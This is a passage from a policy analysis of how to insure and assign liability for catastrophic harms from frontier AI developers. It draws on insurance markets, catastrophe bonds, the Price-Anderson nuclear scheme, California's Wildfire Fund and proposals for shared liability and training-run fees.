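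Everyday AI mistakes largely meet these tests. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it, but no other company lost money. Leung and colleagues rate such "hallucinations", in which a model makes things up, as meeting all six.

AI risk is harder to insure when one fault can hit many clients at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of claiming all of it in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one. Its average cost is the same, but it now needs $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their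 money at risk, premiums rise by $500 million instead of $10 million, and many clients would refuse to pay that much.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Of the eight AI threats that Leung and colleagues score in detail, this concentration scores worst. It fails the insurability tests of independence, limited loss and an acceptable premium.

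Insuring the developers themselves poses a different problem because there are so few of them. If five developers each bought $20 billion of cover and each had a 0.1% chance of a full claim every year, premiums equal to expected claims would total $100 million a year. The insurer would need 200 years of premiums to pay one full claim.

The chance of a catastrophe is also hard to estimate, although insurers have sometimes made good estimates from little data. They once put the chance of a serious nuclear accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But past accidents are a poorer guide to the risk from the next AI model, because a reactor runs for decades on much the same design, while the length of task that an AI agent can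 finish alone has been doubling about every four months.

Trout compared how insurers had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concluded that they price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even if they know little about it, and badly when nobody has thought of it. They were unprepared for terrorism before September 2001 and for the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. People have at least thought of AI-assisted epidemics and AI agents that escape control, so insurers could try to model those.

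An insurer can always cap its own loss in the policy. Trout gives the example of a policy that pays at most $5 million per claim. If a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays only $5 million, because a single event caused them all. The cap makes the risk insurable by leaving the rest of the loss with the company and its victims, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

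Crime is another difficulty for insurers. Insurance against kidnapping may encourage kidnappers by making them more confident that somebody will pay the ransom. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen probably doesn't care whether the developer has insurance, but an insurer can't inspect terrorists or predict how many there will be. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI.

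### How much insurers could pay

The largest single policies that Trout found, for airlines and nuclear operators, had limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several, which is how he reached his figure of about $20 billion for one company. American property and casualty insurers have a surplus of $1.1 trillion, but that money backs every house, car and factory they insure, and he roughly estimates the limits of all those policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. If everyone claimed their full limits at once, the surplus would cover 2 to 4 cents on the dollar, so insurers can't set much of it aside for one AI company.

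Trout and colleagues think a single AI catastrophe with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would "strain but not exceed" what the private insurance market as a whole could bear. They expect limited cover for catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and virtually none above that. For comparison, they estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the country about $150 billion, and Covid-19 about $20 trillion.

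The $50 billion ceiling is an informed expectation, not a calculated limit. The contributors include several people from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers. Most of them have reason to be optimistic about insurance, which makes their low ceiling easier to believe. A payout of $50 billion would cover 5% of the harm in the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, and less than 0.4% of the harm from an epidemic that killed a million people.

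Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every conceivable risk when they list their shares, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it suggests that Anthropic isn't counting on insurance to pay for one.

Insurers could also withdraw cover just when developers need it most. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so aircraft stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped. If one developer caused a catastrophe, even much more careful rivals might lose their cover within weeks.

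### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Much of the cover for AI accidents comes from policies written without AI in mind. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state in their property policies whether they covered cyberattacks.

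Many insurers are now removing silent AI cover. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to add wording that excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and filed what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed sellers' guarantees that their AI systems will perform as promised. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. Its limit is 5% of California's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic incident.

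Leung and colleagues mapped this market as it stood in May 2026. They compared 55 AI threats, taken from security catalogues and other sources, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no position. They found a position in 461 cases.

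| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear | 127 | 28% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 20% |

They worked from advertisements, public filings and press reports instead of signed contracts, and counted an advertisement that names a threat as evidence of cover, so they regard 53% as an upper limit. The broadest exclusion, W. R. Berkley's, applied to 39 of the 55 threats. None of the 26 products covered the combined losses of many companies from one faulty model.

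The threats insurers cover also don't seem to match the incidents being reported. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, in which a system slowly gets worse as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Reported incidents are not insurance claims, and companies may keep quiet about drift, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have little experience of AI losses.

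Most of these products are for businesses that use or adapt AI. According to Trout, developers can draw on their own funds and three ordinary kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a faulty product costs a customer money. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damaged property. Cyber insurance might occasionally pay if a developer's agent made a security breach worse. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear, so developers are probably covered for many small accidents.

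These policies would probably cover little of the harm from a catastrophe. Trout says it is "all but guaranteed" that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-run attack on a power grid could fall under both the war and infrastructure exclusions. An engineered epidemic might fall under none of the three, but claims against the developer would soon reach the policy's limit.

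### Do insurers make their clients safer?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers would act as private regulators. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt this. In a 2025 paper on AI safety, they argued that cyber insurers had helped clients avoid liability while making harm more likely. According to Trout, they found that insurers did this by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. If lawyers keep an investigator's findings secret so that they can't be used in court, other companies can't learn from them.

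Trout and colleagues share this worry and describe other failures in cyber insurance. Insurers kept their data on attacks to themselves and competed on price instead of insisting on basic precautions. Many began to require multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, only as ransomware attacks surged and premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021. Companies with cyber insurance still recover only 28% of their losses from an average breach, which gives insurers less reason to prevent breaches.

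Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led American insurers and anaesthetists to pool their records of settled claims and work out what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many people give the project much of the credit, but other improvements in medicine may explain part of the fall. A study of American drivers gives more direct evidence that insurers can reduce risk. Drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer still.

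Trout tries to explain why insurers reduce accidents in some cases and not in others. Because of moral hazard, insurance can reduce accidents overall only if the client was too careless to start with and the insurer corrects more carelessness than the insurance creates. He thinks frontier AI developers are clearly too careless, mainly because they are racing for market share. Whether insurers could correct this depends on the kind of client, risk, insurer and market.

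| What helps | Why | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few large clients | Inspecting one large company costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones | Yes for developers, no for the many firms that adapt their models |
| High limits on rare disasters | An insurer can't wait for losses to teach it about a risk that could ruin it | No, limits are low and policies exclude many disasters |
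| Clear and strict liability | Lawyers have less room to defeat claims, so safety is a better investment | No, most claims would turn on fault or a defect |
| Harm that appears quickly | The insurer can raise the price for whoever caused it | Sometimes, but a copied model could do harm years later |
| Harm without criminals | The insurer can influence everyone involved | Only for accidents, not for deliberate attacks |
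| A specialist insurer with little competition | Rivals can't take its clients after it has paid to make them safer | No, although one could form |

People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. The highest limit among the AI liability policies described above is half that amount. His model for a good insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

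Having one insurer cover the whole industry could discourage safety improvements under a negligence rule. Courts often judge how careful a company was by comparing it with common practice in its industry. If an insurer helped one developer invent a better safety test, the test might become common practice, and the insurer's other clients would then be at fault for not using it. A sole insurer would want every client to meet the current standard but might prefer that the standard didn't rise. Strict liability removes this problem because developers are liable for the harm they cause even if they met the standard.

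Trout concludes that a law would have to create these conditions. He favours a requirement that applies only to the major developers, covers the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and encourages a specialist insurer, preferably one its clients own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company it alone owns, because nobody independent would then check the developer's work. He warns against a broad rule that would make many AI companies buy policies of about $100 million but let insurers exclude whatever they liked.

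Without such a design, Trout expects insurers to refuse catastrophic cover, fill it with exclusions or charge more than 10% of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5%. At 10%, a $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion a year, a hundred times the expected claims of a developer with a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe. Most of that premium would compensate the insurer for uncertainty, so a careful developer might not get much of a discount.

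An insurer can also lose no more than its policy limit. In the earlier example with three levels of care, moving from partial to full care prevents $4 billion of expected harm, but an insurer with a $20 billion policy saves only $80 million in expected claims. That saving would justify some inspections but not an expensive research programme. The insurer saves nothing from a plan that would cut the harm to $300 billion, because it would pay $20 billion either way. The policy limit therefore weakens the insurer's incentives in the same way that limited assets weaken the developer's.

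### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and Weil and Daniel Reti have proposed a version for AI.

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for three years. Investors put $1 billion into a separate account, which holds safe investments. Each year they receive the interest plus a payment from the developer. If a catastrophe covered by the contract happens, the account pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Otherwise, they get it back after three years. Victims could be paid even if the developer went bankrupt, because the money would already be set aside.

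The developer's payments would also show how likely investors thought a catastrophe was. Unlike most people who give opinions about AI risk, investors would have their own money at stake. If they believed the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year, they would want at least $10 million a year on top of the interest. If they thought it was 0.1%, $1 million might be enough. A regulator could compare developers whose bonds had the same terms, or notice that a bond had lost value after its developer released a new model.

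Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative. Investors know much less than the developer about its models, so someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing them. Investors would also charge more when they were unsure, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a high price reflected a dangerous model or a confusing contract.

A catastrophe bond needs a trigger, an event that makes investors lose their money. For a hurricane, it can be a measured wind speed. Leung and colleagues suggest that an AI bond might use a model's failure or withdrawal, or total insurance claims, but nobody has agreed on a measure. A developer might withdraw a model over a minor fault, and an epidemic could kill thousands without any model going offline. A death count would track the harm more closely, but someone would have to establish that AI caused the deaths and whose model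 it was. Investigators might need longer than the bond's three-year term, so the money would have to stay in the account until they finished.

These bonds are also an expensive way to buy cover, because each dollar of cover needs a dollar set aside in the account. An ordinary insurer backs roughly 30 to 40 dollars of policy limits with each spare dollar. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms seldom move the stock market. An AI catastrophe could lower the value of technology shares that many of these investors also own, so they would probably want a higher return.

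A bond of this size would hardly affect the developer's own decisions, because full care costs $3 billion and would reduce the developer's payments to investors by only about $9 million a year compared with no care. The bond's price could still matter if regulators or customers acted on it, for example by requiring more tests when it rose. Like an insurance premium, though, the price would not reflect the risk of extinction.

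## Industry pools and government backstops

Private insurers expect to cover at most tens of billions of dollars of an AI catastrophe, so developers collectively or the state would have to cover any losses beyond that. The American nuclear industry has used both approaches. In the 1950s the industry argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a cap on owners' liability, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At first an owner's insurance covered $60 million and taxpayers covered up to $500 million more. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, describe how Congress replaced the taxpayers' share in 1975 with a charge on all reactor owners.

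### What American reactor owners would pay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires $500 million of liability insurance for each plant site. Owners buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

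If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, every owner of a large reactor helps pay the rest, whichever reactor failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts this charge at up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme. A 5% surcharge can raise it to $165.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge and the $500 million of site insurance, the total is about $16.3 billion per accident, which is the most the industry can owe. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and these would add about $0.5 billion.

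Nobody has set the $15 billion aside. Reactor owners promise to pay it after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting it all would take more than six years. Faure and Vanden Borre point out that this promise is a bond, not real insurance, and cite a 2004 government report that found the NRC did not look closely at whether owners could pay. American Nuclear Insurers was stricter and asked owners that were limited liability companies for a guarantee from a parent or affiliate with enough assets. An industry pool can therefore have its own judgment-proof problem if some members can't pay their share.

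Victims of a severe release have an easier case than in an ordinary lawsuit, because owners must give up most of their legal defences. The scheme's largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the site insurance. No accident has yet triggered the industry charge.

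Above the cap, the law requires only that Congress "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. The Act doesn't say where the money would come from. The federal government makes a firmer commitment for reactors under 100 megawatts. They carry at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays any damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

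### Why owners watch one another

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners split the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else. It also loses the plant, but the damages alone give it very little reason to be careful. The other owners stand to lose $100 million per reactor if that company does its job badly enough to cause such an accident.

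American nuclear plant owners police one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Owners must join it to get property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the utility's board and the NRC about warnings the two men had ignored.

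It is hard to say how much of this vigilance comes from the industry charge. The charge dates from 1975, but the owners founded the institute only after Three Mile Island, an accident that cost the other owners nothing under Price-Anderson. Trout attributes the vigilance to peer pressure, the constant threat of new regulation and the industry's fragile public trust. An accident anywhere could turn voters and regulators against every plant, which would cost an owner far more than $100 million.

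AI developers share a reputation too, but they compete more directly. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia to run its reactors more safely. A developer that shared its safety methods with a rival might also reveal how its models work.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Defenders answer that it assures victims of money they might not get, or might wait longer for, in an ordinary lawsuit.

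The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a single reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. At a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, that protection would be worth about $740,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $7.4 million, several times what an average site now pays for insurance. Nobody knows the true probability well. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the industry regards the limits as a condition for building any new reactor in the United States, so it must value them highly. That supports the critics, since it suggests the cap leads to more reactors than full liability would.

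The Price-Anderson subsidy has lasted almost seventy years, which makes it harder to defend as a temporary measure. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Act by only ten years, partly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021)). Congress instead extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

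### Japan without a cap, and California's wildfire fund

Japanese law makes a reactor's owner strictly liable without limit. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had ¥120 billion in financial security for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damage to the public has since passed $90 billion, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

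TEPCO could not pay the compensation it owed for the Fukushima nuclear accident, so the Japanese government created a public body that advances it the money for victims. TEPCO and the country's other nuclear utilities repay the advances through yearly contributions. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they could afford, and a higher court reversed the order in 2025.

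Japan created an industry pool only after the accident. The other utilities had no financial reason to watch TEPCO beforehand, because they did not know they would share its bill. Liability for an American accident on the same scale, with three reactors failing at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of Fukushima's damage. But American owners know in advance what they would owe.

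Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), California's largest electric utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in claims from wildfires, one of which had killed 85 people. California can hold a utility liable for a fire its equipment started even if the company was careful. The bankruptcy gave victims a trust valued at $13.5 billion, but half of it was PG&E's own shares, so the amount they received depended on the share price.

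Later that year California set up a $21 billion Wildfire Fund for future fires. Shareholders of the state's three large utilities pay half, and the utilities' customers pay the other half through their bills. PG&E contributes 64.2% of the shareholders' half and San Diego Gas & Electric 4.3%, under a formula that reflects how much fire-prone land each company serves and what it does to reduce fire risk. The fund pays when claims exceed about $1 billion in a year.

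The Wildfire Fund handles moral hazard better than Price-Anderson does, because a utility that acted unreasonably has to pay the fund back. The law limits the repayment only if the utility held a valid state safety certificate and did not consciously disregard people's safety. The fund is still small for the risk it covers. In January 2025 the Eaton fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people and destroyed thousands of buildings. Many victims blame Southern California Edison's equipment, and claims from that one fire could use up most of the fund. That September the legislature approved another $18 billion.

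Other American backstops depend on taxpayers. The Department of Energy reimburses the companies that run its nuclear sites for all the damages they owe, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Damages give those companies no reason to be careful, so the law relies on fines for safety violations and on criminal penalties for staff who knowingly break the rules. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to pay most of insurers' losses from terrorism above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year. The government doesn't charge insurers for this coverage in advance.

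### A capped and insured liability for AI developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, though it says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent builds on this parallel with a proposal that would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid.

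The developer's liability for these events would be strict and exclusive. Exclusive means that victims could claim only from the developer and not from, say, the hospital that used its model. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to each developer, since they don't have to worry about several clients facing claims over the same accident. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

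Trout defends the cap by pointing out that insolvency already limits what a developer pays. If the cap is well above what the developer owns, and the developer must insure up to it, the cap raises the amount at stake. He thinks going much beyond $200 billion would mainly reduce how much AI developers build, without making them more careful.

In 2024, $200 billion was more than any AI start-up was worth. Anthropic's owners now have about $1.1 trillion to lose, so the same cap would limit their losses. In the example with three levels of care, a strictly liable developer with $600 billion takes full care, but with a $200 billion cap, even partial care would only just pay for itself. The cap would therefore have to rise with developers' wealth, and Trout gives no evidence that care stops improving at $200 billion.

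Private insurers would probably sell one developer only about $20 billion of coverage, a tenth of the $200 billion cap. A legislature would have to lower the cap, add an industry charge or let the state cover the rest. Trout expects insurers to pool their money and press for stricter safety rules. A single pool would have no competitors, so he suggests regulating its premiums or having the developers own it.

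The definition would cause disputes as well. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but experts could argue for years about whether an AI agent that broke into another company "easily could have" done something far worse. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disagreements over which AI incidents would qualify for cover.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the others should pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe a larger share. Friedman modelled this on the state funds that require solvent American insurers to pay the claims of a bankrupt one.

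In the earlier example, a developer with $150 billion in assets might cause $1 trillion of harm. Suppose four rivals together can pay the remaining $850 billion.

| Care taken by the developer | Its own expected cost | Rivals' expected bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 8.50 | 10.00 |
| Partial | 1.75 | 4.25 | 6.00 |
| Full | 3.15 | 0.85 | 4.00 |

The developer still prefers to take no care, because it can lose only its own $150 billion. But full care would cost it $1.65 billion and save its rivals $7.65 billion, so they have good reason to press it, or even pay it, to be more careful.

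Friedman expects rivals to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits, and share tools for detecting and preventing dangerous model behaviour. They might also set up a mutual insurer that offers better cover to members who meet higher standards. The largest American law firms insure themselves this way even though they compete for clients.

Rivals would need to see how careful the developer was, though, and frontier developers guard their work closely. The rivals might also wait for one another to act. With four equal rivals, each saves $1.9 billion if the developer takes full care, so any one would be willing to pay the $1.65 billion alone. With ten, each saves less than $0.8 billion, so none would be willing to pay the full amount alone. A developer might also put off safety work in the hope that its rivals would pay for it.

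Friedman would guard against moral hazard mainly by making the developer use up all its own money before its rivals contribute. The developer then has the same reason to be careful as it does today. He would allow exceptions for a developer that society needs to keep in business, perhaps because it is close to a safety breakthrough, and might treat the rivals' money as a loan. The exception looks risky to me for courts or officials to apply, since every large developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

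The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive to improve safeguards. Friedman suggests computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values set during training) and revenue from AI as rough measures of risk. These track a developer's size, so a developer that improved its safeguards without shrinking would owe as much as before. A formula could also count audit results or past incidents, as the Wildfire Fund's formula counts efforts to reduce fire risk.

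Competitors who agree on safety practices may break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but he would add an explicit exemption. However, developers could use safety meetings to delay releases together and keep prices high, or to set standards that small rivals can't afford. A regulator could approve each agreement separately, which would be slower but would leave less room for abuse.

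A pool also has to stay solvent through the disaster it pays for. A $13.7 trillion epidemic could bankrupt most of its members at once, while the same event drove down their share prices. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting the charge and spreading it over years, which leaves victims without full compensation. Without such limits, the government would probably rescue the industry, and developers who expected a rescue would have less reason to monitor one another.

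Shared liability gives rival firms no financial reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages. Agreements they make to avoid smaller catastrophes might still help if the same safeguards reduce both risks.

### A fee before each training run

Trout's other 2024 proposal covers uninsurable harms. Developers training a model above a set amount of computing would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout measures computing in "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses them. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a yearly survey.

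Developers have an obvious reason to understate the danger, and no later event can show who was right about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. The survey asks, for example, whether a model trained with a certain amount of computing has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster within five years.
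2. Each expert answers, and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share.
4. The government pays the experts according to their scores, with a smaller reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose the experts predict on average that 20% will say yes, and 35% do. Each yes earns about 0.56 points and each no loses about 0.21. The rule rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to agree than the average expert does. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and gets the best expected score by saying what she believes. This holds only if she thinks most of the others are answering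 honestly.

To encourage honest answers to the survey that sets developers' fees, Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from running their own surveys just beforehand. To stop a developer from talking down its own fee, the government could make the payments for honesty very large or ignore the developer's answers when setting that fee. But a developer whose answers didn't affect its own fee could gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks. The handful of developers would also meet every year, so they might learn to go easy on one another.

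If most experts honestly make the same mistake, the Truth Serum will pay them for it, and the fee will be too high or too low. Trout says the available studies fit the theory, but that it needs more tests. Those tests can't include catastrophes, and experts who badly want AI development to slow down or speed up might give up a small payment to influence the fee.

The fee also has to reward care. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees because they were a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power, so they rewarded owners only for building smaller plants. But he recommends setting his own fee by effective compute. If five careless developers each pay a $10 billion fee and one starts to take full care, at a cost of $3 billion, the average risk falls from 1% to 0.82%. That developer's fee then falls by only $1.8 billion. Individual fees, which he mentions at one point, would solve the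 problem if the experts knew how careful each developer was.

Trout would spend the money on safety research. Developers underfund such research because their rivals benefit from it too, so he would add public money through a formula called quadratic financing. The government takes the square root of each contribution to a project, adds these up and squares the total to set the project's funding. If one developer gives $100 million, the project gets $100 million. If four developers give $25 million each, it gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but a developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among partners, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

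Unlike a capped liability or an industry pool, the fee also works for harms that would leave no court to award damages, because developers pay it before anything happens. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too, so for that risk the programme is really a tax. For a 1 in a million chance of extinction, the tax would be the same $110 billion as before, and for a 1 in 10,000 chance it would be $11 trillion. No developer could pay the second amount, so the survey would in effect decide whether the run went ahead, and small disagreements among experts about tiny probabilities would matter a great deal.

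### Developers outside the scheme

Each of these schemes raises its members' costs, which helps developers that don't join. A foreign developer could train a model without paying a fee or sharing in rivals' losses, and an American one could move its training abroad. The United States could charge any company that sells access to a model in the country, but the charge wouldn't apply to a foreign developer that gives its model away.

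Open-weight models are especially hard to fit into shared liability. If a small laboratory that publishes its models joins the pool, its richer rivals pay for nearly all the harm its models cause and can't withdraw the published copies. If it stays out, victims can collect only from the laboratory. Trout's exclusive liability has a similar gap, because someone who removes a model's safeguards might escape claims even when the publisher has no money to pay them. The training fee works better for publishers, who pay it before release like everyone else. It would still miss people who modify a published model using too little computing to reach the threshold.

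A treaty could bring in foreign developers, and nuclear power offers precedents. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, operators' insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. The total is about a tenth of what American owners would pay under Price-Anderson. The United States belongs to a different convention, which would add only about $57 million after an American accident. Governments agreed to raise the Paris amounts to these levels in 2004, partly in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but the increase did not take effect until 2022.

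## When permission in advance must replace damages afterwards

A developer that pays a fee before each training run can go ahead however dangerous the run is, whereas under ex ante regulation an official can refuse permission. The official can therefore prevent harms that the threat of damages doesn't deter, but may know less about the model than the people who built it.

The usual way of choosing between the two systems comes from Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that a law journal published the following year. He compares them on four points:

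1. whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk
2. whether the firm could pay for the harm
3. whether the firm would face a lawsuit at all
4. what each system costs to run.

Cutting down a tree in a back garden suits liability on all four criteria. The owner knows the tree and the neighbour's garage better than an official would, can usually pay for damage to the garage, and can't hide who caused it. Hotel fires and dam collapses, by contrast, can cost more than the owners have. Shavell (1983), who gives the tree example in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, suggests that society has sorted risks between liability and regulation roughly along these lines, though he warns against reading too much into the match.

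### Ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit

Frontier AI fails the ability-to-pay test once the harm exceeds what the developer is worth. A regulator can avoid this problem because it penalizes the firm for breaking a rule, so the penalty can be small enough for the firm to pay.

The developer with $150 billion, whose model might do $1,000 billion of harm, would pay $1.65 billion more on average under strict liability if it took full care than if it took none. Suppose a regulator requires full care, checks half of all releases and fines a developer $4 billion for falling short. Taking no care would then cost the developer another $2 billion on average, so it would comply. It could pay the fine more than thirty times over, and the regulator could collect it without waiting for a catastrophe.

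Fines, like damages, won't deter a firm with almost no assets. Shavell (2005) accepts in *Liability for Accidents* that regulators may need criminal penalties in such cases.

Lawsuits are also uncertain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. The paper adds that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. A regulator who tests whether a model will help thieves doesn't have to link it to any one victim. This advantage is smaller when an accident leaves good records, as the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 did.

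### Who knows more about the risk

The strongest argument for liability is that a developer knows more about its model than a regulator does. The developer knows how it trained the model and which test results worried its staff, while a regulator may have to set one rule for models that differ greatly.

Suppose half of all releases involve a model that could do $100 billion of harm and half involve one that could do $1,000 billion. Care costs the same for both and cuts the chance of an accident as in the earlier example. Each developer knows which kind it has, but the regulator doesn't. The table shows the cost to society, including care, in billions of dollars.

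| Rule | Less dangerous model | More dangerous model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best level of care for each model | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| Regulator requires full care for both | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.55 |
| Strict liability, developer with $150 billion | 1.0 | 10.0 | 5.50 |
| Strict liability, developer with $450 billion | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.50 |
| Strict liability, developer with $1,100 billion | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 |

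The uniform rule wastes money on the less dangerous model. It is still much better than relying on liability when the developer has $150 billion, and about as good as relying on liability when the developer has $450 billion. A test that let the regulator tell the two kinds of model apart would save an average of $1.05 billion per release, so it would be worth running if it cost less than that.

The example makes liability look better than it is by assuming that developers know how dangerous their models are. Even Weil, who favours liability, says that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Governments may also know things that developers don't, such as which steps in making a pathogen most amateurs fail at, and may have to keep them secret. Shavell extends his model to a danger that only the regulator understands. When the danger is greater than firms believe, the regulator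 should set a stricter standard, because liability only makes firms guard against the risk they perceive.

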